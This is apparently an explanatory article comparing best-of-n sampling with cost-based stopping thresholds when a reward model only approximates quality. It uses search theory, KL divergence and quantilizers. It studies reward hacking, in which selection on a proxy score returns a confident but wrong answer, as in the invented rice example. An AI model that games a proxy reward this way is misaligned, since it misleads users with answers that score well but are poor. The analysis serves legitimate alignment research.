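# Stopping thresholds for best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model: how far the threshold limits over-optimisation

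## What are best-of-n sampling, a proxy reward and a stopping threshold?

A language model generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers, one much better than the other. Best-of-n sampling takes advantage of this variation by asking the model for n answers, scoring each one and returning the one with the highest score. With a stopping threshold, a program instead scores answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches the threshold. In both cases the score usually comes from a second model that only approximates what people want, so both methods can return a bad answer that scores well.

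### Base policy, proxy reward and true reward

The base policy is the model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt, before any selection. Draws from it are independent.

The scores come from a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train the reward model to predict their choices. For mathematics and code, the scorer may instead be a verifier, which estimates whether the answer is correct. Either way, the score is the proxy reward, R. The true reward, U, is the quality that R should measure. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between R and U to a shortage of good human labels and the difficulty of turning goals such as helpfulness or safety into a number.

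U is normally unknown when a response is selected (otherwise one would select on it), so researchers study the gap in settings where they can observe U. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its labels. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran much of their work on tasks with checkable answers, where U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

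A reward model trained on comparisons learns how answers to the same prompt compare with each other, but nothing ties its scale on one prompt to its scale on another. A score of 7 may be excellent for one question and mediocre for the next, which is why *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) treats raw scores as not comparable across prompts. This matters for a threshold, which is a number on that scale, but not for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the answers.

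### The two rules

Best-of-n works as follows.

1. Fix n in advance.
2. Draw n answers independently from the base policy.
3. Score each answer with the proxy.
4. Return the answer with the highest R.

Best-of-n sampling is popular because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it needs no extra training and works with almost any model, since the reward model only reranks finished answers. Some authors, including Gao and colleagues, also call it "rejection sampling". That name is confusing here because in statistics it refers to procedures that accept or reject draws one by one, which are more like the threshold rule.

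Best-of-n can waste draws because it uses the same n for every prompt. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) observe in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* that some prompts yield a strong answer after a few draws while others need many. The threshold rule lets the number of draws vary between prompts.

1. Fix a reservation threshold, τ.
2. Draw one answer from the base policy and score it.
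3. If R is at or above τ, return the answer and stop.
4. Otherwise draw again.

Every answer before the last one scored below τ, so the accepted answer is always the highest-scoring one drawn. In that sense the threshold rule is also best-of-n sampling, except that the scores determine n. If τ is higher than any score the model's answers can reach, the rule never stops, so a working system would need a limit on the number of draws.

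There are several ways to choose τ. One experiment in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) sets it at 1.25 times the median score of a calibration sample, which makes sense only when scores are positive. Kalayci and colleagues set τ to the score at which the expected gain from another draw equals the sample cost, c, a penalty per draw in the same units as the reward. Jacobson and colleagues describe most thresholds in current adaptive methods as heuristic, set ad hoc or tuned on a validation set. They also note a practical drawback of drawing answers one at a time. A server with spare capacity can generate all n answers of a best-of-n run in parallel, whereas a strictly sequential rule requires each answer to be scored before the next is drawn.

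### The rules on one list of answers

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the base policy generates the six answers below, in that order. The answers and numbers are invented. Neither rule can use the last column.

| Draw | Answer | Proxy reward R | True reward U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vague: "a few days" | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2 | Right number of days, no storage advice | 5.6 | 6 |
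| 3 | Right number of days, with storage advice | 7.3 | 8 |
| 4 | Discusses uncooked rice | 2.9 | 2 |
| 5 | Long, confident, neatly laid out, and wrong: "two weeks" | 9.4 | 1 |
| 6 | Right but terse | 6.2 | 7 |

Best-of-6 returns draw 5, the worst answer on the list. Sampling with a threshold of τ = 7 stops at draw 3, the best answer, without generating the other three.

A threshold sets a minimum score for the accepted answer but no maximum, and it does not detect wrong answers. Best-of-4 would also have returned draw 3, and a threshold of 9 would have rejected draw 3 and accepted draw 5. Even at τ = 7, the good result depends partly on the order of the draws. Two of the six answers meet that threshold, and in a random order each would be equally likely to come first. The threshold rule would therefore return the wrong answer half the time, whereas best-of-6 would return it every time.

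### Goodhart's law, the winner's curse and over-optimisation

The failure in the table is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. Gao and colleagues give the familiar modern wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect more exactly, as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They distinguish four kinds, of which two need nothing more than selection. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and whoever selects high scores selects high noise along with high quality. In the extremal kind, the answers with extreme scores differ from the ordinary answers on which the proxy was accurate. Gao and colleagues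 illustrate this with length: if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. (The remaining two kinds, causal and adversarial, involve someone intervening in the system or gaming the measure.)

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model of selection pressure, a "regulator" picks a cutoff and permits only states whose proxy value reaches it. A stopping threshold is therefore one of the simplest ways to trigger Goodhart's law, and any protection against it has to come from where the cutoff is set.

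The winner's curse is the regressional effect as it applies to the winning option. The term comes from auctions for offshore oil leases, where each company estimated the value of the same field and the highest bidder tended to be the one that had overestimated it most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same overestimation can be expected whenever someone picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased. If every answer has a true reward of exactly 0 and the proxy adds random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected top score is entirely error, and it rises from about 0.85 among 3 answers to 1.54 among 10 and 2.51 among 100.

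Khalaf and colleagues apply the winner's curse to best-of-n, arguing that with more candidates, the selected one is more likely to have a badly inflated score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for models that choose actions based on images and instructions.

An inflated score does not by itself make the chosen answer worse. In the calculation above, U stays at 0 however large n becomes, and only the forecast becomes less accurate. If noise is modest and quality varies, the top-scoring answer can be both overestimated and the best available. Over-optimisation is the worse case, in which harder selection on the proxy makes true reward fall while proxy reward keeps rising. Many papers call this reward hacking, though their definitions vary. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality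 of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the term for high estimated reward without real improvement. Khalaf and colleagues require an actual decline, and they call the setting beyond which it begins the "hacking threshold". For best-of-n, this threshold is a value of n, unlike τ, which is a score.

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this rising-then-falling shape. Where the turn comes, and whether there is one, depends on how the proxy errs.

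### How to measure the selection

To compare two selection rules, we need to describe how far each moves the output away from the base policy. In a simple example, the base policy produces answer A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and only B is correct.

| Answer | R | Base policy | After best-of-2 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
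| B (correct) | 5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| C (wrong) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

Best-of-2 returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.39. The density ratio is an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability under the base policy. For C, it is 0.36 / 0.20 = 1.8.

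KL divergence condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average of their natural logarithms, with each answer weighted by its probability after selection, and its unit is the nat:

0.25 × ln 0.5 + 0.39 × ln 1.3 + 0.36 × ln 1.8 ≈ 0.14 nats.

A KL divergence of 0 would mean that selection had changed nothing. Selection pressure, or Goodhart pressure, is movement away from the base policy caused by selecting on the proxy. KL divergence is the usual but imperfect measure of it. Gao and colleagues found it reliable for tracking a single method and advise against using it to compare different methods. Changes in behaviour unrelated to reward still add to the KL divergence, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect while adding little.

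Suppose the same policy is used with a threshold of τ = 5. The acceptance probability, a, is the chance that a single draw scores at or above τ, here 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The rule never returns A. It returns B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, twice their original probabilities. The mean excess is the average amount by which accepted scores exceed the threshold. B exceeds it by 0 and C by 3, so the mean excess is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 0.6.

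The threshold keeps the odds of B to C at 3 to 2, the same as in the base policy. Best-of-2 shifts the odds toward C, which scores higher, and a larger n would shift them further.

### Two things that may be unknown

Papers on adaptive sampling often promise to work when the reward distribution is "unknown". The word can cover two quite different kinds of ignorance.

One unknown is the distribution of proxy scores. Before the first draw, a program does not know whether a score of 9 on this prompt is routine or a one-in-a-thousand event, but it can estimate this by sampling. If 50 of 1,000 answers score 9 or more, the acceptance probability at τ = 9 is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and further draws reduce that error. Kalayci and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm that starts without the score distribution and updates its estimate of the right threshold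 as scores arrive. It aims to maximise the best score found minus the cost of the draws, so when the score is only a proxy, a stopping rule that is optimal in their sense is optimal for the proxy reward R.

The other kind of ignorance concerns the proxy's error, that is, how good answers with a given score are on average. Suppose the base policy's answers to two prompts, each about a different software library, have exactly the same distribution of proxy scores. Answers scoring above 9 are excellent on the first prompt, but on the second they call functions that do not exist. Drawing more samples and scoring them with R would not reveal this difference, because the prompts differ only in U. Someone has to measure U by running the code, checking a reference answer or asking a competent person. Gui and colleagues state that their method for judging whether high scores can be trusted needs such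 labelled outcomes, whereas methods that look only at the shape of the score distribution do not.

A program can therefore learn to set τ at exactly the cutoff for the top 5% of scores without any information about whether that is a good threshold.

A threshold may still do less damage than best-of-n. Once an answer scores above the threshold, a higher score gives it no further advantage, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest score it has found, which becomes more extreme as n grows. But a threshold accepts any answer that scores above it, including answers like the two-week rice, and raising τ also pushes selection towards extreme scores. The central questions are how far a given τ limits over-optimisation compared with a given n, and whether anyone can choose a safe τ without knowing how the proxy errs.

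## How does the cost of a sample set the threshold?

One way to choose τ is to work out when another answer stops being worth its cost. The mathematics comes from search theory, a branch of economics and statistics that studies when to stop paying to see more alternatives. Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, credit four papers from 1960 and 1961 with solving the basic problem. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, applied the solution to unemployment. In McCall's simplest model, a worker pays a cost c for each job offer, knows the distribution the offers come from, and accepts or rejects each one as it arrives. The best policy is to reject every offer below a single critical wage.

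Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended the idea to alternatives that differ from one another. A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of rewards, and she may keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman showed how to calculate a "reservation price" for each box from its cost and distribution alone. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

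Sampling one language model repeatedly on one prompt is the special case in which all the boxes are identical. The order no longer matters, and the only decision left is when to stop. (The general version has uses too. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, treat different models as different boxes and use reservation prices to decide which models to assess more carefully before sending one of them a query.)

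A program draws answers at a cost of c each and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its objective is to maximise that reward minus the total cost of the draws. We assume for now that the distribution of proxy scores on the prompt is known and that the number of draws is unlimited. *BEACON* (2025) and the algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues pursue the same objective without assuming a known distribution.

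### The reservation equation

Suppose the best score so far is y. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, derive the threshold by comparing two options. Stopping now gives y. Drawing once more and then stopping gives the larger of y and the new score R, minus c. A low new score does no harm beyond its cost, because y is still available. The extra draw therefore pays, on average, if

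E[(R − y)+] > c,

where E means the expected value and (R − y)+ is the amount by which R exceeds y, or zero if it does not. The left-hand side shrinks as y rises, since a better answer is harder to improve on, while c stays the same. The threshold is the score at which the two are equal:

E[(R − τ)+] = c.

This is the reservation equation. McCall's reading of it is that the marginal cost of another offer equals its expected marginal return.

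In the three-answer example from the previous section, A, B and C score 2, 5 and 8 and have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the best answer so far is B, only C would improve on it, so the expected gain from another draw is 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6. The right threshold is therefore τ = 5 if a draw costs 0.6.

Now suppose the cost halves to 0.3. The equation becomes 0.2 × (8 − τ) = 0.3, which gives τ = 6.5, and sampling continues until C appears. Only B is correct, so halving the cost cuts the share of correct answers from 60% to zero. The model and the reward model are the same as before, but the lower cost makes it optimal to wait for a higher proxy reward.

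### Why one fixed threshold is enough

Thomas Ferguson argues in *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, part of his text on optimal stopping, that the same threshold should apply to every draw, because a searcher who rejects an offer faces the same problem as at the start. The money already spent is gone, and future draws come from the same distribution as before. If V is the expected net return of the whole search at the outset, then after any rejection the expected net return from then on is also V. The searcher should therefore accept a score of at least V and reject anything lower. V then equals the expected value of the larger of R and V, minus c, which rearranges into the reservation equation with V in place of τ.

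So the threshold equals the value of the search. In the example with c = 0.6, an accepted answer scores 6.2 and takes two draws on average. Those draws cost 1.2, so the search is worth 6.2 − 1.2 = 5, which is also the threshold.

This argument assumes that a rejected offer is lost, as a job might be when a worker turns it down. A program can store its earlier answers, but with unlimited draws this makes no difference. Every stored answer scored below τ and is still not worth accepting, because the prospects from further sampling have not changed.

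Storing earlier answers does matter if the number of draws is limited. A program that discarded them would have to lower its threshold as the limit approached, because it would have nothing to return if it rejected its last answer. If the program stores them, Weitzman's rule for n identical boxes uses the same τ for every draw, and the program returns the best of the n answers if none reaches τ. A system that stores its answers can therefore use the same threshold with a limit as without one, although its expected net return will be lower than τ.

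Could a cleverer rule do better, perhaps by being choosy at first and lenient later? Ferguson and Klass give a short proof that it could not, using an inequality due to David Burdick. The best score after n draws cannot exceed τ plus the sum of all the amounts by which individual scores exceeded τ. Subtracting the costs gives

best score − nc ≤ τ + the sum over all draws of [(R − τ)+ − c].

By the reservation equation, each term in the sum averages zero. Choosing when to stop cannot raise the expected sum above zero, at least if the expected number of samples is finite, so no stopping rule has an expected net return above τ.

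The proof assumes draws from a known distribution. If the program has to learn the distribution as it samples, each score carries information about later ones, and Weitzman warned that search with that kind of dependence can become very complicated.

### From the cost to the number of draws

The reservation equation becomes easier to interpret when split into two parts. The expected gain from a draw is the acceptance probability, a, multiplied by the mean excess. Therefore

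a × mean excess = c, or a = c / mean excess.

If each draw succeeds with probability a, the expected number of draws is 1/a, as McCall's model also has it. So

expected draws = mean excess / c.

Multiplying by c shows that the average total cost of sampling equals the mean excess, which is the average amount by which accepted answers beat the threshold. The cost therefore cancels the excess, which is another way of seeing why the net return is τ.

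How long sampling continues therefore depends on the mean excess at the threshold. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) describes the mean excess as a standard tool in insurance and risk management, and notes that it is called mean residual life in survival analysis. As the threshold rises, the mean excess can shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on the distribution's upper tail, that is, how quickly high scores become rare. The acceptance probability *a* also determines the KL divergence, which is ln(1/*a*) for continuous scores.

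### Three score distributions at the same cost

The following calculations illustrate the equation using a cost of c = 0.01 per sample and three textbook distributions. They do not describe any particular reward model.

Exponential scores with mean 1 exceed x with probability e^(−x). Because the distribution is memoryless, scores above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average. Dividing the cost per sample, 0.01, by this average excess gives an acceptance probability of 0.01, so the threshold is ln 100 ≈ 4.61 and the expected number of draws is 100.

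Standard normal scores have a thinner tail, so the mean excess shrinks as the threshold rises. If φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability, the reservation equation is

φ(τ) − τ × [1 − Φ(τ)] = 0.01.

Solving numerically gives τ ≈ 1.94. About 2.6% of draws reach that score, so sampling takes about 38 draws on average. The draws that reach it exceed it by an average of 0.38.

Pareto scores with index 2 and minimum 1 exceed x with probability 1/x². *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the mean excess of a Pareto distribution over a threshold τ as τ/(α − 1), where α is the index, so here the mean excess is τ. The equation becomes (1/τ²) × τ = 0.01, so τ = 100, which only one draw in 10,000 reaches.

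| Scores | τ | Acceptance probability | Mean excess | Expected draws at c = 0.01 | Expected draws at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.94 | 0.026 | 0.38 | 38 | about 300 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pareto, index 2, minimum 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Part of the difference from the exponential case comes from the scale of the Pareto scores, which have a mean of 2. Halving them to give a mean of 1 still leaves a threshold of 25 and an expected 2,500 draws. When the acceptance probability is small, about 37% of runs take more draws than the average, and about 5% take more than three times the average.

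As the last column shows, cutting the cost of a sample to a tenth raises the expected number of draws about eightfold for normal scores, tenfold for exponential scores and a hundredfold for Pareto scores. A maximum possible score limits the search much more tightly. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ferguson's chapter gives a threshold of τ = 1 − √(2c), which is about 0.86 at c = 0.01 and takes about seven draws to reach on average.

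The usual proof that the threshold rule is optimal assumes finite variance, but a Pareto distribution with index 2 has infinite variance. Ferguson and Klass found that with infinite variance, some other stopping rules have both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so their expected value does not exist. If one instead compares rules by their average result over many repeated searches, the threshold rule remains optimal as long as the mean is finite. This result is reassuring about the mathematics, but much less so about the rule's usefulness if the highest scores are errors.

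### High quality or large errors?

The cost-based threshold, or reservation price, depends only on the upper part of the score distribution. Weitzman pointed out that rearranging the probabilities below the threshold leaves it unchanged, while spreading out the rewards at the top raises it. This is sensible for a searcher who observes true rewards. The searcher can discard a disappointing draw, so a small chance of an outstanding one is worth another draw.

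*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a simplified version of Weitzman's example with two boxes. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Opening only A gives an expected net return of 62.5, against 28 for only B. But B has a reservation price of 140 and A only 70, so the optimal policy opens B first, because finding the 240 would end the search without paying to open A. This policy has an expected net return of 78, compared with 75 for starting with A.

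With a proxy reward, a long shot may be an answer that has some chance of scoring high because of the reward model's error. Take two prompts on which the proxy scores are exponential with mean 1. The proxy is perfect on the first, so R = U, while on the second every answer has a true reward of 0 and the scores are entirely error. The reservation equation contains the distribution of R but not that of U, so both prompts get a threshold of 4.61 and an expected 100 draws, at a total cost of 1. On the first prompt, the user gains 4.61 after costs. On the second, the user incurs the cost of 1 and gets an answer no better than the first one drawn. That cost would be 100 if the scores had the Pareto distribution above.

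Error can also lengthen the search when the proxy is informative. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and the proxy adds independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the proxy scores rises to about 1.41, so at c = 0.01 the threshold rises from 1.94 to 2.92 and the expected number of draws rises from 38 to about 52. But each draw is less useful, because on average half of any score above zero is error. Someone who knew this could halve every score before solving the reservation equation, and would then expect to make only about 28 draws, fewer than the 38 expected without error.

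In this normal case the harm is mostly wasted sampling, since higher-scoring answers are still better on average. The harm is worse in the three-answer example, because a higher threshold selects a wrong answer over a correct one. The relationship between R and U determines which of these happens.

Mistakes about the score distribution can also lead to far too many draws. McCall showed that workers who overestimate the wages they can get search for longer than they expect and longer than they should. For exponential scores with mean μ, Kalayci and colleagues' formula for the threshold is τ = μ × ln(μ/c). At c = 0.01, a program that uses μ = 1 when the true mean is 0.5 sets τ at 4.61 instead of 1.96, and its expected number of draws rises from 50 to 10,000.

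### What counts as the cost?

The cost of a draw might include computing time, the AI provider's charge and the user's waiting time. Scoring the draw adds to this cost. McCall's list of costs for job seekers was similarly mixed and included transport, forgone alternatives and the psychological cost of looking for work. The cost per draw, c, must be in the same units as the reward, but there is no natural way to convert reward-model scores into money or time.

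Someone therefore has to decide what a point of reward is worth. Suppose that generating and scoring an answer costs 0.2 cents. Then c is 0.01 for a user who would pay 20 cents for an extra point of reward, and 0.001 for one who would pay $2. If scores are exponential with mean 1, the first user's threshold leads to 100 draws on average and the second's to 1,000, with the same model and prompt.

Fisch and colleagues make a similar point about estimates of model quality. They used published API prices from August 2026 to compare the costs of different estimators, but they treat the trade-off between cost and accuracy as a characteristic of the user. In their mathematics experiment, a correct answer was worth 1 and using the stronger model cost 0.66. They set the cost this high so that the stronger model would be worth using only when the router was confident that it would succeed and the cheaper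 model would fail. Kalayci and colleagues tried costs between 0.0002 and 0.002 times the maximum utility. They acknowledge that costs and utilities may be hard to estimate, and offer a variant in which the user specifies a target quality instead.

Waiting time can enter either as part of c or as a discount on rewards that arrive later. Weitzman used a discount. If each draw multiplies the value of the eventual reward by β, the equation becomes

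c = β × E[(R − τ)+] − (1 − β) × τ.

For exponentially distributed scores at c = 0.01, a discount of 0.1% per draw (β = 0.999) lowers the threshold from 4.61 to 4.25 and the expected number of draws from 100 to about 70.

The equation also assumes that each draw has a separate cost. Berger, Ezra and colleagues (2023), in *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost*, show how badly the equation can fail when draws share a cost. In their example, each of two boxes contains 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, and a payment of 1 opens either box or both. Each box alone has an expected reward of 2/3, so it is not worth opening. Opening both gives a 5/9 chance of finding at least one 2, for an expected profit of 1/9.

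Some servers can generate several answers in parallel for little more than the price of one, or in about the same time. The natural way to account for this is to treat each batch as a single draw, with the batch's highest score as R and the cost of the whole batch as c. McCall suggested the same treatment for a worker who receives several job offers at once. The program then runs best-of-n within each batch, so it no longer returns the first answer to reach the threshold.

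### How rescaling the reward changes the rule

Adding a constant to every score has no effect on the search. The threshold rises by the same constant and the program accepts the same answers. (With discounting this is no longer true, because a percentage discount depends on where zero is.)

Multiplying every score by 10 while leaving c at 0.01 has the same effect as cutting c to 0.001. In the exponential example, this raises the expected number of draws from 100 to 1,000. Only the ratio between the cost and the scale of the reward matters, as Kalayci and colleagues note for their utility scale. If a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are more spread out and doesn't adjust c, the effect is the same as lowering the cost of each sample.

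Stretching the scale unevenly can have a larger effect. If R is exponential with mean 1, then e^(R/2) has the Pareto distribution used above. Both scales rank answers in the same order, so best-of-n returns the same answer on either. But the cost-based rule stops after an average of 100 draws on the exponential scale and 10,000 on the Pareto scale. Choosing c therefore also requires judging whether an improvement in score from 8 to 9 is worth as much as one from 2 to 3. That judgement can't be based on a reward model that only has to rank answers correctly.

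Kalayci and colleagues avoid some of this sensitivity by converting scores into an estimate of how likely a user is to accept the answer. The estimate reaches its maximum at their chosen benchmark, the 99th percentile of scores for the prompt, and stays there for all higher scores. When the score distribution is known, the optimal threshold is always below this maximum, so at least 1% of draws exceed the threshold and the expected number of draws is at most 100, however heavy the tail of the original scores.

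## How much selection pressure does a threshold apply, compared with best-of-n?

With the same average number of draws, a threshold applies more selection pressure than best-of-n and reaches higher proxy rewards. But a lower threshold can match the KL divergence of best-of-n with well under half the draws, and at that setting it returns the most extreme scores less often than best-of-n does.

### What the threshold rule returns

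Take an answer y that scores at or above τ and has probability π(y) under the base policy. The program returns y at draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fall short, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1), and draw k is y. Adding up over all k gives

P(output = y) = π(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = π(y) / a.

If a draw from the base policy reaches the threshold with probability a, stopping at the first such draw makes every acceptable answer 1/a times as likely as it was under the base policy and every other answer impossible. This ratio is the same for every answer the program can return, so the KL divergence from the base policy is exactly ln(1/a), even when scores tie. The program also takes 1/a draws on average. If one draw in 16 reaches the threshold, for example, the program takes 16 draws on average, each acceptable answer becomes 16 times as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 16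 = 2.77 nats.

For the cost-based thresholds of the previous section, the expected number of draws was the mean excess divided by c, so their selection pressure, measured by KL divergence, is ln(mean excess / c). At c = 0.01, this is 3.6 nats for the normal scores, 4.6 for the exponential scores and 9.2 for the Pareto scores. Dividing c by ten adds about 2.1, 2.3 and 4.6 nats respectively.

These figures measure how strongly a rule selects, not whether the selection helps. Accepting only the lowest-scoring 1% of answers would give the same KL divergence as accepting only the highest-scoring 1%.

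### Thresholds and quantilizers

Restricting a base distribution to its top-scoring fraction is an established proposal in AI safety. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that does this a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), explains that an agent that maximises expected utility can arrive at unintended solutions when its utility function omits something its operators care about. A quantilizer instead picks at random among the better options.

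Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines a q-quantilizer as a rule that ranks actions by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks a random action from the top 10%. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With continuous scores, the threshold rule is a quantilizer with q = a.

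Ties make a small difference because a threshold must accept or reject all answers with the same score. In the three-answer example, it can accept C alone (20% of draws), B and C (50%), or all three answers. A 0.4-quantilizer would return B half the time and C half the time. A program can reproduce this by always accepting C and accepting B with probability 2/3.

A more practical difference is that a quantilizer fixes the fraction of answers it accepts, whereas a stopping threshold fixes the score, so the fraction accepted varies by prompt. If 30% of answers to one prompt score above 7 but only 0.1% of answers to another do, τ = 7 gives a density ratio of 3.3 for the first prompt and 1,000 for the second. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests building a quantilizer from a language model by estimating the score at the chosen percentile, then sampling until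 an answer scores higher. The commenter calls best-of-n simpler and "almost as good".

### What best-of-n returns

Assume for now that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, and let F(R) be the share of the base policy's answers that score below R. Best-of-n returns an answer with score R if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower. There are n draws that could produce it, and the others all score lower with probability F(R)^(n−1). The density ratio is therefore

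n × F(R)^(n−1).

Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that rises steadily with its score and approaches n at the top. For n = 16, the highest-scoring answers become almost 16 times as likely, while an answer with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

To get the KL divergence, write u for F(R), the score percentile of the returned answer expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the density ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. Among answers that best-of-n returns, u behaves like the largest of n uniform random numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. So

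KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers quote it as if it always held. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. For any n, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit. In the three-answer example, best-of-2 had a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, compared with 0.19 from the formula.

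The formula's error is small when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula should therefore work well for long free-form answers and badly for one-word answers. It also fails when a verifier only gives pass or fail, because most scores are then tied.

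### Sixteen draws, compared three ways

The table below applies these formulas to best-of-16 and three thresholds. The average density ratio is the mean over returned answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) and related work call it coverage. The mean score percentile is also the chance that the returned answer outscores a fresh draw from the base policy.

| Rule | Average draws | KL (nats) | Average density ratio | Maximum density ratio | Mean score percentile |
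|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 16 | 0.941 |
| Threshold with the same draws (a = 1/16) | 16 | 2.77 | 16 | 16 | 0.969 |
| Threshold with the same mean percentile (a = 0.118) | 8.5 | 2.14 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.941 |
| Threshold with the same KL (a = 0.160) | 6.3 | 1.84 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.920 |

For the same average number of draws, the threshold rule scores higher because it distributes them differently across runs. In 36% of runs, none of the 16 draws in best-of-16 lands in the top sixteenth of scores, so the program returns something lower. In other runs, two or more draws land there when one would have been enough. The threshold rule stops at the first draw that lands there, and the draws this saves in some runs let it continue for longer in others. This extra selection raises the KL divergence by exactly (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 0.94 at n = 16 and approaches 1 as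 n grows.

At the same average number of draws, a threshold protects against the most extreme scores no better than best-of-n does, even though its density ratio is flat above τ. Best-of-16 returns an answer from the top 0.1% of scores in 1.59% of runs, and the threshold rule does so in 1.60%. Both rates are about 16 times that of a single draw.

The protection appears at a lower threshold. At a = 0.160, which matches the KL divergence of best-of-16, the share of outputs from the top 0.1% falls to 0.63%. The mean percentile is lower, at 0.920 against 0.941, but the program needs only 6.3 draws on average. For large n, a threshold matches the KL divergence of best-of-n with about n/e draws, or 37% as many. The threshold that took 100 draws in the exponential example applies as much pressure, measured by KL divergence, as best-of-271.

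### Why the ranking changes

Whether a threshold applies more selection pressure than best-of-n depends on the measure. Best-of-16 gives a mean score percentile of 0.941. A threshold set to give the same mean has a higher KL divergence (2.14 nats against 1.84), a nearly equal average density ratio (8.5 against 8.3) and a much lower maximum density ratio (8.5 against 16). KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm shrinks large ratios. A rule that makes a few answers 16 times as likely can therefore have a lower KL divergence than one that makes a broader group 8.5 times as likely.

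Each measure also has its own best rule:

- **KL divergence.** The density ratio should grow exponentially with the score. For score percentiles, the lowest KL divergence that gives a mean of 0.941 is 1.833 nats, so best-of-16 is within 0.002 nats of the minimum.
- **Average density ratio.** The density ratio should be zero up to some score and then rise in a straight line. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes an algorithm that approximates this distribution.
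- **Maximum density ratio.** The flat distribution of a quantilizer is best. As *When to use quantilization* explains in summarising Taylor's results, no other distribution with the same maximum gets more proxy reward. If no answer may become more than 16 times as likely, the most one can do is give the full 16-fold increase to the highest-scoring answers until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens after the top sixteenth.

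Sriraman and Block use a measure closer to the maximum density ratio. It counts only the part of each output's probability that exceeds M times its probability under the base policy. With M set to 6.3, the KL-matched threshold scores zero and best-of-16 scores 0.25.

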